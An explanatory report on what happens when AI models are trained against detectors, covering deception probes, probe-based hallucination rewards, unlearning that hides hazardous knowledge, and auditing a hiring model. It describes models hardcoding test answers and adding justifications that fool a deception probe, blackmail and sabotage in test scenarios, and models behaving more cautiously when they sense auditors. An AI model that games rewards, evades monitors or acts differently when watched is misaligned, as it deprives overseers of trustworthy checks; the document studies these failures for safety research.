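If a probe can detect dishonesty in a model's activations, a developer can penalize the model during training whenever the probe fires. The model may become honest, or it may keep deceiving in ways that the probe misses. Training a model to seem less aware of tests raises the same doubt. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to find out which happens.

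### A task that rewards cheating

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model had to write short Python functions, and each prompt included the test that would decide its reward. One exercise asked for the sum of the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and the test checked that the function returned 28 for n = 2. A correct function computes n²(2n² − 1), which gives 28 for n = 2 and 153 for n = 3. A function that returns 28 for every input also passes. This cheating is called hardcoding, and the researchers withheld other tests that expose it.

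The researchers did not instruct the model to cheat, and they describe the cheating as occurring naturally. But they penalised long outputs, which made hardcoding the highest-scoring strategy.

The probe learned from ordinary conversations, not code. In a typical example, a user asks for a truthful fact and the assistant replies either that the sky is blue or that it is green. The user then asks whether the reply was truthful, and the assistant says "Yes". The probe learns to tell the honest "Yes" from the dishonest one using the model's activations at that word. Before the reinforcement learning, it also worked on code, ranking a hardcoded solution as more deceptive than an honest one about 99% of the time.

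### The penalty and the limit on drift

In simplified form, training scores each response y as

score(y) = reward(y) − α · probe(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where probe(y) is the probe's reading, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to it. The last term penalises responses that have become much more likely than they used to be. Averaged over the new model's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so this limit on drift is known as KL regularisation.

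An invented example shows why a developer might need both penalties. Set α to 0.5 and β to 0.1, and suppose the model can answer in three ways:

| | Reward | Probe reading | Log ratio | Score, probe penalty only | Score, KL penalty only | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Plain hardcoding | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
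| Hardcoding with a justification | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

With only the probe penalty, the model does best by cheating and adding a justification that keeps the probe's reading low. It does best by hardcoding without a justification when only the KL penalty applies. When both apply, the justified version is no longer the best option, because the original model would hardly ever have written it and the KL penalty is therefore large. A log ratio of 5 means that the trained model is about 150 times as likely as the original to write a given output.

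To classify what a trained model had learned, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the probe on the model's activations, then had the original model process the same text and ran the probe on that too:

| Outcome | Code | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | General | Silent | Silent |
| Blatant deception | Hardcoded | Fires | Fires |
| Obfuscated activations | Hardcoded | Silent | Fires |
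| Obfuscated policy | Hardcoded, usually with a justification | Silent | Silent |

If the probe fires only on the original model, the trained model's activations have changed. If it fires on neither model, the text itself evades the probe. Both changes hide dishonesty without correcting it, and only the held-out tests distinguish an obfuscated policy from an honest one.

### How the trained models behaved

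Reinforcement learning made the probe unreliable even without a probe penalty. In the trained model, general deception probes ranked hardcoded solutions as more deceptive only 38% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held whether the probes were trained before or after the reinforcement learning. Adding the penalty did not increase the drift.

The models seem to have learned to represent hardcoding as honest. The share of responses that judged it acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A deception probe may then be correct not to flag the cheating, because the model doesn't represent its answer as a lie. The models still contained information about the hardcoding, since a new probe trained on examples from the coding task detected it perfectly. But training such a probe requires someone to know what the cheating looks like.

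The probe penalty encouraged obfuscated policies. Gemma-3-12B wrote a function that always returns 0 and followed it with praise such as "Score: 100" and "Perfect!" Gemma-3-27B hardcoded the number 12 and called a direct return "a common practice". Llama-3-70B called its function "a hack to pass a single test case" and offered to write a proper one if the user supplied more tests. Llama's answer is a borderline case because it is truthful but still provides a function that doesn't work.

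By the end of training, such responses often had lower deception scores than honest solutions, so a very low score is no evidence of honesty.

Raising both penalties made honest models more common. With β at 0.1, the probe penalty reliably produced honest models, and they passed the full set of tests about as often as models trained without the incentive to hardcode. This held for all four models in the study. In the conference abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the researchers write that sufficiently strong penalties "reliably yield honest policies", but the abstract on the website of FAR.AI, their research organisation, has "can yield" in place of "reliably yield".

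The weaker wording suits a developer facing a new task, who would have to find settings that work for it. Taufeeque and colleagues could recognise success because they had held-out tests, and they advise proper validation to rule out an obfuscated policy. Their exercises were also simple, so the original models could probably solve many of them already. A strict limit on drift does little harm in that case, but it could hinder a model that has to learn something new.

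Another approach avoids rewarding a model for disguising its cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. This can also remove cheating that the monitor missed. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

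### Why training changes the text and not the activations

Taufeeque and colleagues proved that the probe penalty puts no direct pressure on a model's activations under policy-gradient training, the usual way to do reinforcement learning on language models. This training samples several responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the probe affects training only through the scores.

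At any point in training, a model has only one set of activations for a given text. It can't sample the same hardcoded function once with suspicious activations and once with innocent ones, so training can't select between the two. Training can only select between different texts, such as a hardcoded function with a good excuse and the same function without one.

The mathematics makes the same point. Let R(y) be the score of a response. If R depends on the model's weights through the probe, the slope of the average score with respect to those weights is

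Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇R(y)

The sum containing ∇log π(y) makes high-scoring texts more likely. The sum containing ∇R(y) would change the activations behind each text to raise its score. Policy-gradient methods treat the score as a fixed number and leave out the ∇R(y) sum. The attribution penalties that hid gender in credit models were not limited in this way, because the developer could use the gradient of the explanation.

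The proof rules out only direct pressure. Every update that changes a model's text also changes its activations a little, and experiments that rewarded models for getting harmful text past a probe produced some lasting changes in the activations. Unlike the coding task, those tasks offered no honest way to earn the reward.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B as follows:

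1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the claims in it, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When that probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A separate probe scores the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked the claims by searching the web. They spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,000.

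They also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, which built Taufeeque and colleagues' cross-check into the reward. A change in the trained model's activations alone therefore can't raise the reward, but misleading text still could. To discourage that, the researchers used simple probes and multiplied their scores by ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic.

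The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that came from correcting answers as the model wrote them:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| The model fixes or withdraws individual false claims | 13 |

Even the untrained model gained about 25 points when corrections were inserted into its answers. Someone who downloads the trained model without the probes gets only the 10% reduction. That reduction does seem substantive rather than a result of the model saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points.

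### Checking the probes after training

Prasad and colleagues ran the probes that flag false claims on the trained model's own activations. Between 85% and 88% of the flagged claims were false, and the probes caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. They evidently still worked, but the researchers report no matching figures for the original model, so the probes' accuracy could have dropped somewhat. Training also never used the probes' readings of these activations as a reward.

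A better check uses the reward probes, which training did optimise against. The researchers had the model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes used the original model's activations or the trained model's. This comparison used a single training run.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the study, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't really compare the two, because with the frozen copy, the model had nothing to gain from changing its representations. It does show that these probes remained usable after ordinary drift over 360 training steps, unlike the deception probes in the coding task.

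Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same prompts and tools it had used to label the training data. If it consistently labelled some kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn that error and the evaluation would not detect it. The researchers audited many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

### The dispute over training on model internals

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes using interpretability tools to guide what models learn. He accepts that the naive method, sending gradients back through a probe, fails because the model learns to fool the probe. But he argues that other methods have held up, including rewards from a frozen copy of the model, and that researchers shouldn't rule them out in advance.

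Critics call training on model internals "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, a check that plays no part in training. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its activations. A developer who also trains on the activations has no deeper level left to check. Critics also expect AI companies to adopt any such method that proves useful, without waiting for evidence that their detectors still work.

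Their concern is partly about Goodfire's business. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

Good detectors are also becoming more valuable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic sees monitoring activations as more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating from a clear internal signal. A company could use such probes to monitor a model or to train it, but the critics fear that training against the probes would make them useless as monitors.

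Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training but does not claim that companies should already use it on their most advanced models. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on a model's behaviour but forbid those based on its internals. There are also many tools for examining internals, and training that breaks one linear probe may leave others intact. Nanda adds that nobody yet has a lie detector good enough to be the trusted final test.

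The coding experiment supports parts of both positions. General deception probes failed together, so holding one back while training the model against another may not provide an independent check. But they also failed when the model hadn't been trained against any of them, so leaving a detector out of training isn't enough to keep it reliable. The probe that did work was trained afterwards on examples of the cheating.

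McGrath proposes training models with tools that take little compute and testing them with different, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and notes that tools built on the same assumptions may share weaknesses.

Researchers who defend this kind of training have suggested several conditions for it:

- Developers should keep other detectors out of training, choose ones unlikely to fail in the same way, and check them afterwards.
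- Gradients should not pass through the probe.
- The penalties on detected dishonesty and on drift should both be strong.
- The task should offer an honest way to earn the reward that the model can easily find.

They are less sure whether to retrain the probe as the model changes. Nanda worries that repeated retraining would push the model towards representations that no probe can read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining barely changed how often models became honest, but that result doesn't show whether other detectors would still work on those models.

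### When the training resembles the test

Training can use up a behavioural test in the same way as a probe. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied invented scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Amounts of text are in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes:

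| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

In separate automated audits, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on the larger set of similar scenarios didn't reduce misalignment, even though the two look equally good on the test alone. Training on the similar scenarios was therefore a partial edit, and after it a good score on that test was no longer much evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

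Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained this way. Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the first experiment on suppressing evaluation awareness, almost never blackmailed anyone on the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the answers also mattered. They had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned responses was 19% instead of about 1%. Separately, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of those texts resembled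 the test.

The audits cover only some of the ways a model can go wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later reported other failures in advanced industry models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Training aimed at a test can still improve results beyond that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also improved results in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. Having to improve several benchmarks together may have ruled out methods that suited only one.

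## Unlearning: removing hazardous knowledge or hiding it

A model trained on much of the internet may contain facts that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove such facts and keep the rest of the model's knowledge. It may have to remove thousands of facts, whereas concept erasure targets a single attribute, such as gender.

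Researchers commonly measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. If unlearning lowers the score to 25% and leaves scores on ordinary subjects unchanged, the model may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or it may still contain that knowledge and have only stopped using it to answer.

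### Disturbing the activations

In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). According to their abstract, RMU lowers a model's scores on WMDP but maintains its general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science.

RMU changes a model's activations at one chosen layer. Let a be the original model's activations for a text and a′ the edited model's. Training minimises two terms:

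- ‖a′ − c·u‖² on hazardous texts, where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training and c is a large number
- ‖a′ − a‖² on harmless texts

The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. The second keeps the activations for other texts unchanged.

Neither term requires the facts to disappear. A model can satisfy both by recognising the hazardous subject and adding a large meaningless vector to its activations. Researchers who examined one RMU model in 2024 found roughly this. The model answered hazardous questions with gibberish, which suggested the knowledge was still there, because a model that had never learned the subject would probably give coherent wrong answers. When the researchers cancelled the added vector, the model became coherent again and regained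 about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

The effect was therefore mostly shallow in biology, but less clearly so in cybersecurity. The researchers suspected that RMU had also taken over neurons that the model needed for these subjects, which would do deeper damage, but their checks were inconclusive. They spent only a few days on one fairly small model.

### A low score with the knowledge still there

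In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported a much broader check in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, they examined public models that other developers had trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

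The ordinary test asks the model to choose A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on it. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. An invented question, "Which planet is the largest?", shows how the two tests can disagree:

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full answer |
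|---|---|---|
| A. Mars | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B. Jupiter | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| C. Venus | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| D. Saturn | 0.23 | 0.004 |

This model picks Mars, but its letter probabilities are so close together that the choice seems random. Yet it gives "Jupiter" by far the highest probability of the four full answers, so something in its weights still favours the right answer.

凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. Guessing would put it first a quarter of the time. Some right answers may read more naturally than the wrong ones, which could be checked by testing a model that was never trained on the subject. The result is good evidence that the information is still in the weights, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user could get it, because ranking an answer first is easier than writing it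 out.

The study found two main ways in which unlearning hid the answers:

- Some methods work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. When the model reads cybersecurity text, a disturbance disrupts the rest of its computation, much as in the RMU model. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of this kind.
- Others suppress the answer late. The model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers, and the last layers then push it down. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, does this, and so do three other methods called NPO, SimNPO and TAR. They greatly strengthen a group of neurons that are active on all text, usually by 3 to 50 times.

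In both cases, training suppressed the knowledge, and the developers may have believed they were removing it. Neither case involves a model deliberately pretending not to know something.

Reversing these changes gave further evidence that the knowledge remained. In some models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the right answers back in first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling a single shift that unlearning had caused in the activations raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before the shift was cancelled, these models had shares below half, so they were apparently not among the 14. A model can therefore do badly even on the stricter test and still contain most of the knowledge.

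Hazardous knowledge is difficult to remove cleanly, partly because of how models store facts. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neurons also contribute to more than one fact. In one Llama model, the same neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who disabled it to remove the first fact might weaken the second.

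### Retraining on some facts and testing others

An auditor can also look for hidden knowledge by retraining the model. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the birthdays of 100 people. The auditor retrains it on 20 of the birthdays and asks for the other 80. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so the retraining can't have taught the model the other 80. If the model now gets many of them right, they must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

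Deeb and Roger ran a test of this kind in 2024. According to 凤凰网, the models' accuracy on facts outside the retraining data recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

If the facts used for testing can be inferred from those used for retraining, a model might learn them afresh instead of recovering them. Retraining may also teach a model how to answer a type of question, so the auditor should give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts and compare the two. A model that recovers nothing may still have the knowledge, since longer or different retraining might have brought it back.

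### Influences that cancel out

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used this test alongside a measurement of individual neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, which is gradient × input applied inside the network. The score is positive if the neuron makes the right answer more likely and negative if the neuron makes it less likely.

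With invented numbers, the difference between erasing and hiding looks like this:

| | Positive influence | Negative influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Knowledge erased | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Knowledge hidden | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The model's output could be the same in the last two rows. Hiding the knowledge resembles the bank's tax trick, in which two large contributions almost cancelled. Anything that weakens the negative contribution will bring the answer back.

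The researchers tested five common unlearning methods, including RMU, on small language models. In most cases, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. They describe this as creating "spurious unlearning neurons", though these are existing neurons that begin to suppress knowledge.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning loss:

unlearning loss + λ · change in the negative influences since the last training step

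where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the model can't easily lower the right answer's probability by adding suppression, it has to reduce the positive influence instead. Like the earlier penalties on attributions, this one makes the penalised scores poor evidence of success, so retraining is a better test.

For that test, the researchers made two models with about 3 billion parameters unlearn facts about celebrities. They then retrained them on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, or on 1,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. The table gives the highest accuracy the models reached on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data, in per cent:

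| Method | Llama: 10% of facts | Llama: 30% of facts | Llama: unrelated examples | Qwen: 10% of facts | Qwen: 30% of facts | Qwen: unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 17 | 53 | 67 | 64 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 | 42 | 47 | 24 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 48 | 18 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 29 | 13 |

Every model started at 0% because the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong after unlearning. The questions had three possible answers, so a model that guessed again would get about a third of them right. Only results above a third are therefore evidence of recovery. By that standard, gradient ascent and RMU clearly left knowledge behind. The evidence that unrelated examples restore that knowledge is much weaker than the paper suggests, because only two of the twelve combinations of existing method and model scored above a third.

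SSIUU never did, but neither did NPO on Llama, so SSIUU's lead there means little. The tests were probably small too, since gradient ascent's figure on Llama with 10% of the facts was 68.42%, which is what 13 right answers out of 19 would give.

SSIUU did less well on a second dataset, about invented authors, where the score measures how much of the right answer's wording the model reproduces. After retraining on 10% of the forgotten material, RMU's score rose from 14 to 88, almost the original model's 90. SSIUU's rose from 18 to 32, and to 38 with 30% of the material. Some of the increase may come from learning how such answers are worded, and SSIUU's increase was the smallest of the methods tested. Still, the paper's statement that SSIUU "reliably erases target knowledge" is too strong for these results, which come from tests of small models on personal facts, not hazardous knowledge.

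Heavy suppression can also reveal the answer. Yang and colleagues read the intermediate layers of a model trained with gradient difference, a variant of gradient ascent, to see which of two answers it favoured. In some layers it favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so someone who always chose the other answer would be right about 80% of the time. With SSIUU, the model favoured the right answer close to 50% of the time.

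### Guarded services and downloadable weights

Most of these edits are partial. After unlearning, the models answer questions about the unwanted subject less well, but modest retraining or a change to a few dozen neurons can undo much of the effect.

A partial edit can still be valuable if people can reach the model only through a company's service. Users can't examine the activations or change the weights, and the company can add filters, watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. Suppressing knowledge adds one more obstacle for someone looking for help with an attack. Suppression may even suit the company better than deletion, because the same knowledge of cybersecurity can help to patch a vulnerability or to exploit it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio that aims to restrict such knowledge while keeping it available to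 trusted users.

The obstacle is weaker if clever prompts can get round it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but still reveal it in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) automates the search for such prompts by having one language model write and refine them while another scores the answers for leaks. A company can run this kind of test before release and repeat it as people find new prompts. It should also repeat the recovery test if it lets customers fine-tune the model.

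None of these protections applies once people can download the weights. Anyone can retrain a copy without filters or monitoring and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that an adversary can defeat current unlearning methods with just a few steps of fine-tuning. A downloadable model's score after determined retraining therefore matters much more than its score at release.

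The alternative is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's measured advantage over guessing.

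Chen and colleagues didn't test how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning could restore, but they cite another team's finding that filtering made downloadable models more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful text. Someone could still teach a filtered model the missing facts, but would first have to find them. If a model only suppresses its knowledge, training it on a few of the facts may bring back the rest.

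## The access and tests an auditor needs

Suppose a vendor sells employers software that reads CVs and recommends about half of all applicants for interview. Last year an auditor found that it recommended men 12 percentage points more often than women with the same CVs. The vendor now says it has fixed this, and offers a new explanation in which gender has no influence. The auditor has to test whether the decisions have changed too.

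### Is the audited model the one customers use?

Every later result depends on the audited system being the one customers use, because the vendor could apply the fix only during the audit. The auditor can open an ordinary employer's account, submit the same CVs there and through the audit interface, and compare the answers. If the two systems disagree on 2% of CVs, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. Because language models can also give different answers to the same input, the auditor should submit each CV to the customer account twice and check whether answers differ more often between the two interfaces than between the two customer-account runs.

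If the deployed system and the audited copy give the same answers on a sample of CVs, this shows only that they agree on CVs like those. An auditor who can inspect the vendor's servers can compare digital fingerprints of the deployed model's files and the audited copy's files. If the fingerprints match, the two models are the same for every input. The auditor still has to check the prompt, the filters and any steering code that the vendor runs around the model, because the fingerprint doesn't cover them.

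### The same CV with a different name

Next, the auditor makes two copies of each CV, one with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's, and compares the decisions. This is the hiring version of flipping gender in the credit model, and it requires only black-box access. It is hard to know how many CVs to use.

Suppose first that the auditor sends different CVs for men and women. The number needed in each group is about

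n = 7.85 · 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the interview rate and d is the gap to detect. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). With p at 0.5, a 12-point gap needs 273 applications per group and a 2-point gap needs about 9,800. Because the formula divides by d², a gap one sixth as large needs 36 times as many applications.

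Pairs need fewer because most of the variation in decisions comes from the CVs. By chance, one group may get more of the strong ones, and the auditor needs a large sample to average this out. When both copies have the same qualifications, that variation cancels, and the formula becomes

number of pairs = 7.85 · m / d²

where m is the share of pairs in which the two copies get different decisions.

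| Gap to detect | Separate CVs, per group | Pairs, if 20% disagree | Pairs, if 10% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 273 | 109 | impossible |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 628 | 314 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 3,900 | about 2,000 |

One cell is impossible because a 12-point gap requires at least 12% of pairs to disagree. If the decisions on the two copies were unrelated and the interview rate were 50%, half the pairs would disagree and pairing would save nothing.

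These figures assume that each pair comes from a different CV. An auditor who makes 2,000 pairs by trying 20 sets of names on each of 100 CVs has less information than the table suggests. The hiring study used about 220 pairs. If 10% of pairs disagree, a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap but will usually miss a 2-point gap.

Failing to find a gap is weak evidence of a fix unless the sample is large. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable and report a confidence interval for the measured gap. With 2,000 pairs, of which 10% disagree, the 95% interval is the measured gap plus or minus about 1.4 points. This would rule out a real gap of 2 points if the measured gap were zero, but not if it were 1 point.

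The paired test, like flipping gender in the credit model, misses proxies such as career breaks. So the auditor also has to compare interview rates between real male and female applicants with similar qualifications.

### CVs the vendor has never seen

The vendor has had a year to train on the CVs from the last audit, so the auditor should use new ones from other employers and occupations. Some should signal gender without a name, for example by mentioning a women's sports team. The auditor should also vary the job description and keep some CVs unused for next year.

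An auditor needs both borderline and randomly chosen CVs. Verma and colleagues found that auditing borderline cases left a company less room to change its model afterwards than auditing random ones, especially when the model was a neural network. A name is also most likely to change the decision for borderline applicants. But the gap among them will probably be larger than the gap among all applicants, so the auditor needs the random sample to estimate the overall gap. Finding the borderline cases requires the model's confidence scores as well as its decisions.

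New CVs are less useful if the model can detect that they come from an auditor. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not write this.

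Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. The hiring auditor can use both records of real decisions, to see how the software treats today's applicants, and invented CVs, to see how it would treat applicants that no customer has had yet.

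### A different look inside

The auditor should ask for the training code and logs, find out which measures the vendor trained against, and test the model with different ones. If the vendor used a linear probe, for example, the auditor can train nonlinear probes within each occupation. The auditor can also steer the model along its gender direction and check whether this changes decisions more than steering along random directions that disturb the model equally.

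If gender can still be read from the model's representations and steering along it easily changes who gets an interview, an update may undo the fix, even if the model passes the paired test. As with the mortgage models, these results are not evidence that the model currently discriminates.

### Light retraining

Employers may fine-tune the software on their own records, and the vendor will update it. To test whether the fix lasts through these changes, the auditor briefly fine-tunes a copy on hiring decisions that treat men and women alike, then repeats the paired test. As in the recovery test for unlearned facts, the auditor needs a control. They give the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the gap, to check whether the new data introduces one.

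If the gap returns only in the vendor's model, the fix was a partial edit. A large rebound is easy to detect. For example, detecting an 8-point gap takes about 245 pairs if 20% of them disagree. If the gap stays closed, the auditor knows only that the fix survives this retraining.

### Side effects

The vendor could have closed the gap by rejecting more men, or by recommending nearly everyone. The auditor should run last year's model and this year's on the same CVs and record each group's interview rate under both. To check whether the new model still picks well-qualified people, experienced recruiters can rate a sample of the CVs without seeing the names.

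The auditor should also repeat the paired test for race, age and disability, because an edit aimed at gender may change how the model treats other groups. Each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If there are no real gaps, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but requires about 70% more pairs to detect gaps as reliably.

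### After deployment

An audit covers only one version of the software, so the auditor should repeat the paired test through an ordinary customer account after every update to the model or its prompt. The auditor should also run it at times the vendor can't predict.

Real decisions are a useful second source, but they accumulate slowly. An employer with 250 male and 250 female applicants a month would need about five weeks to detect a 12-point gap and more than three years to detect a 2-point one. Pooling data from many employers shortens the wait, but averaging can mask a gap at one employer. A gap among real applicants may also reflect their qualifications, so it does not show bias by itself, but it is a reason to rerun the paired test.

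### How much access is enough

The vendor may offer the auditor only an interface that accepts a CV and returns yes or no. Casper and colleagues argue that such access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. The auditor can't study the model separately from the filters around it, and can't fine-tune it, which rules out the retraining test. They also criticise Google for telling the European Union, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code.

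*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes two advantages of black-box tests over stronger access. They work the same way whatever kind of model the vendor uses, and they avoid some of the risks. For this audit, they are enough to measure the gap in decisions, which is the most important result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

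| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and sets instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal answers with steered ones | 22.3% |

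The three best tools don't use the model's activations. They worked this well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, then learned to deny it by imitating evasive answers. On these models, five white-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had also penalised confessions, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the same tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

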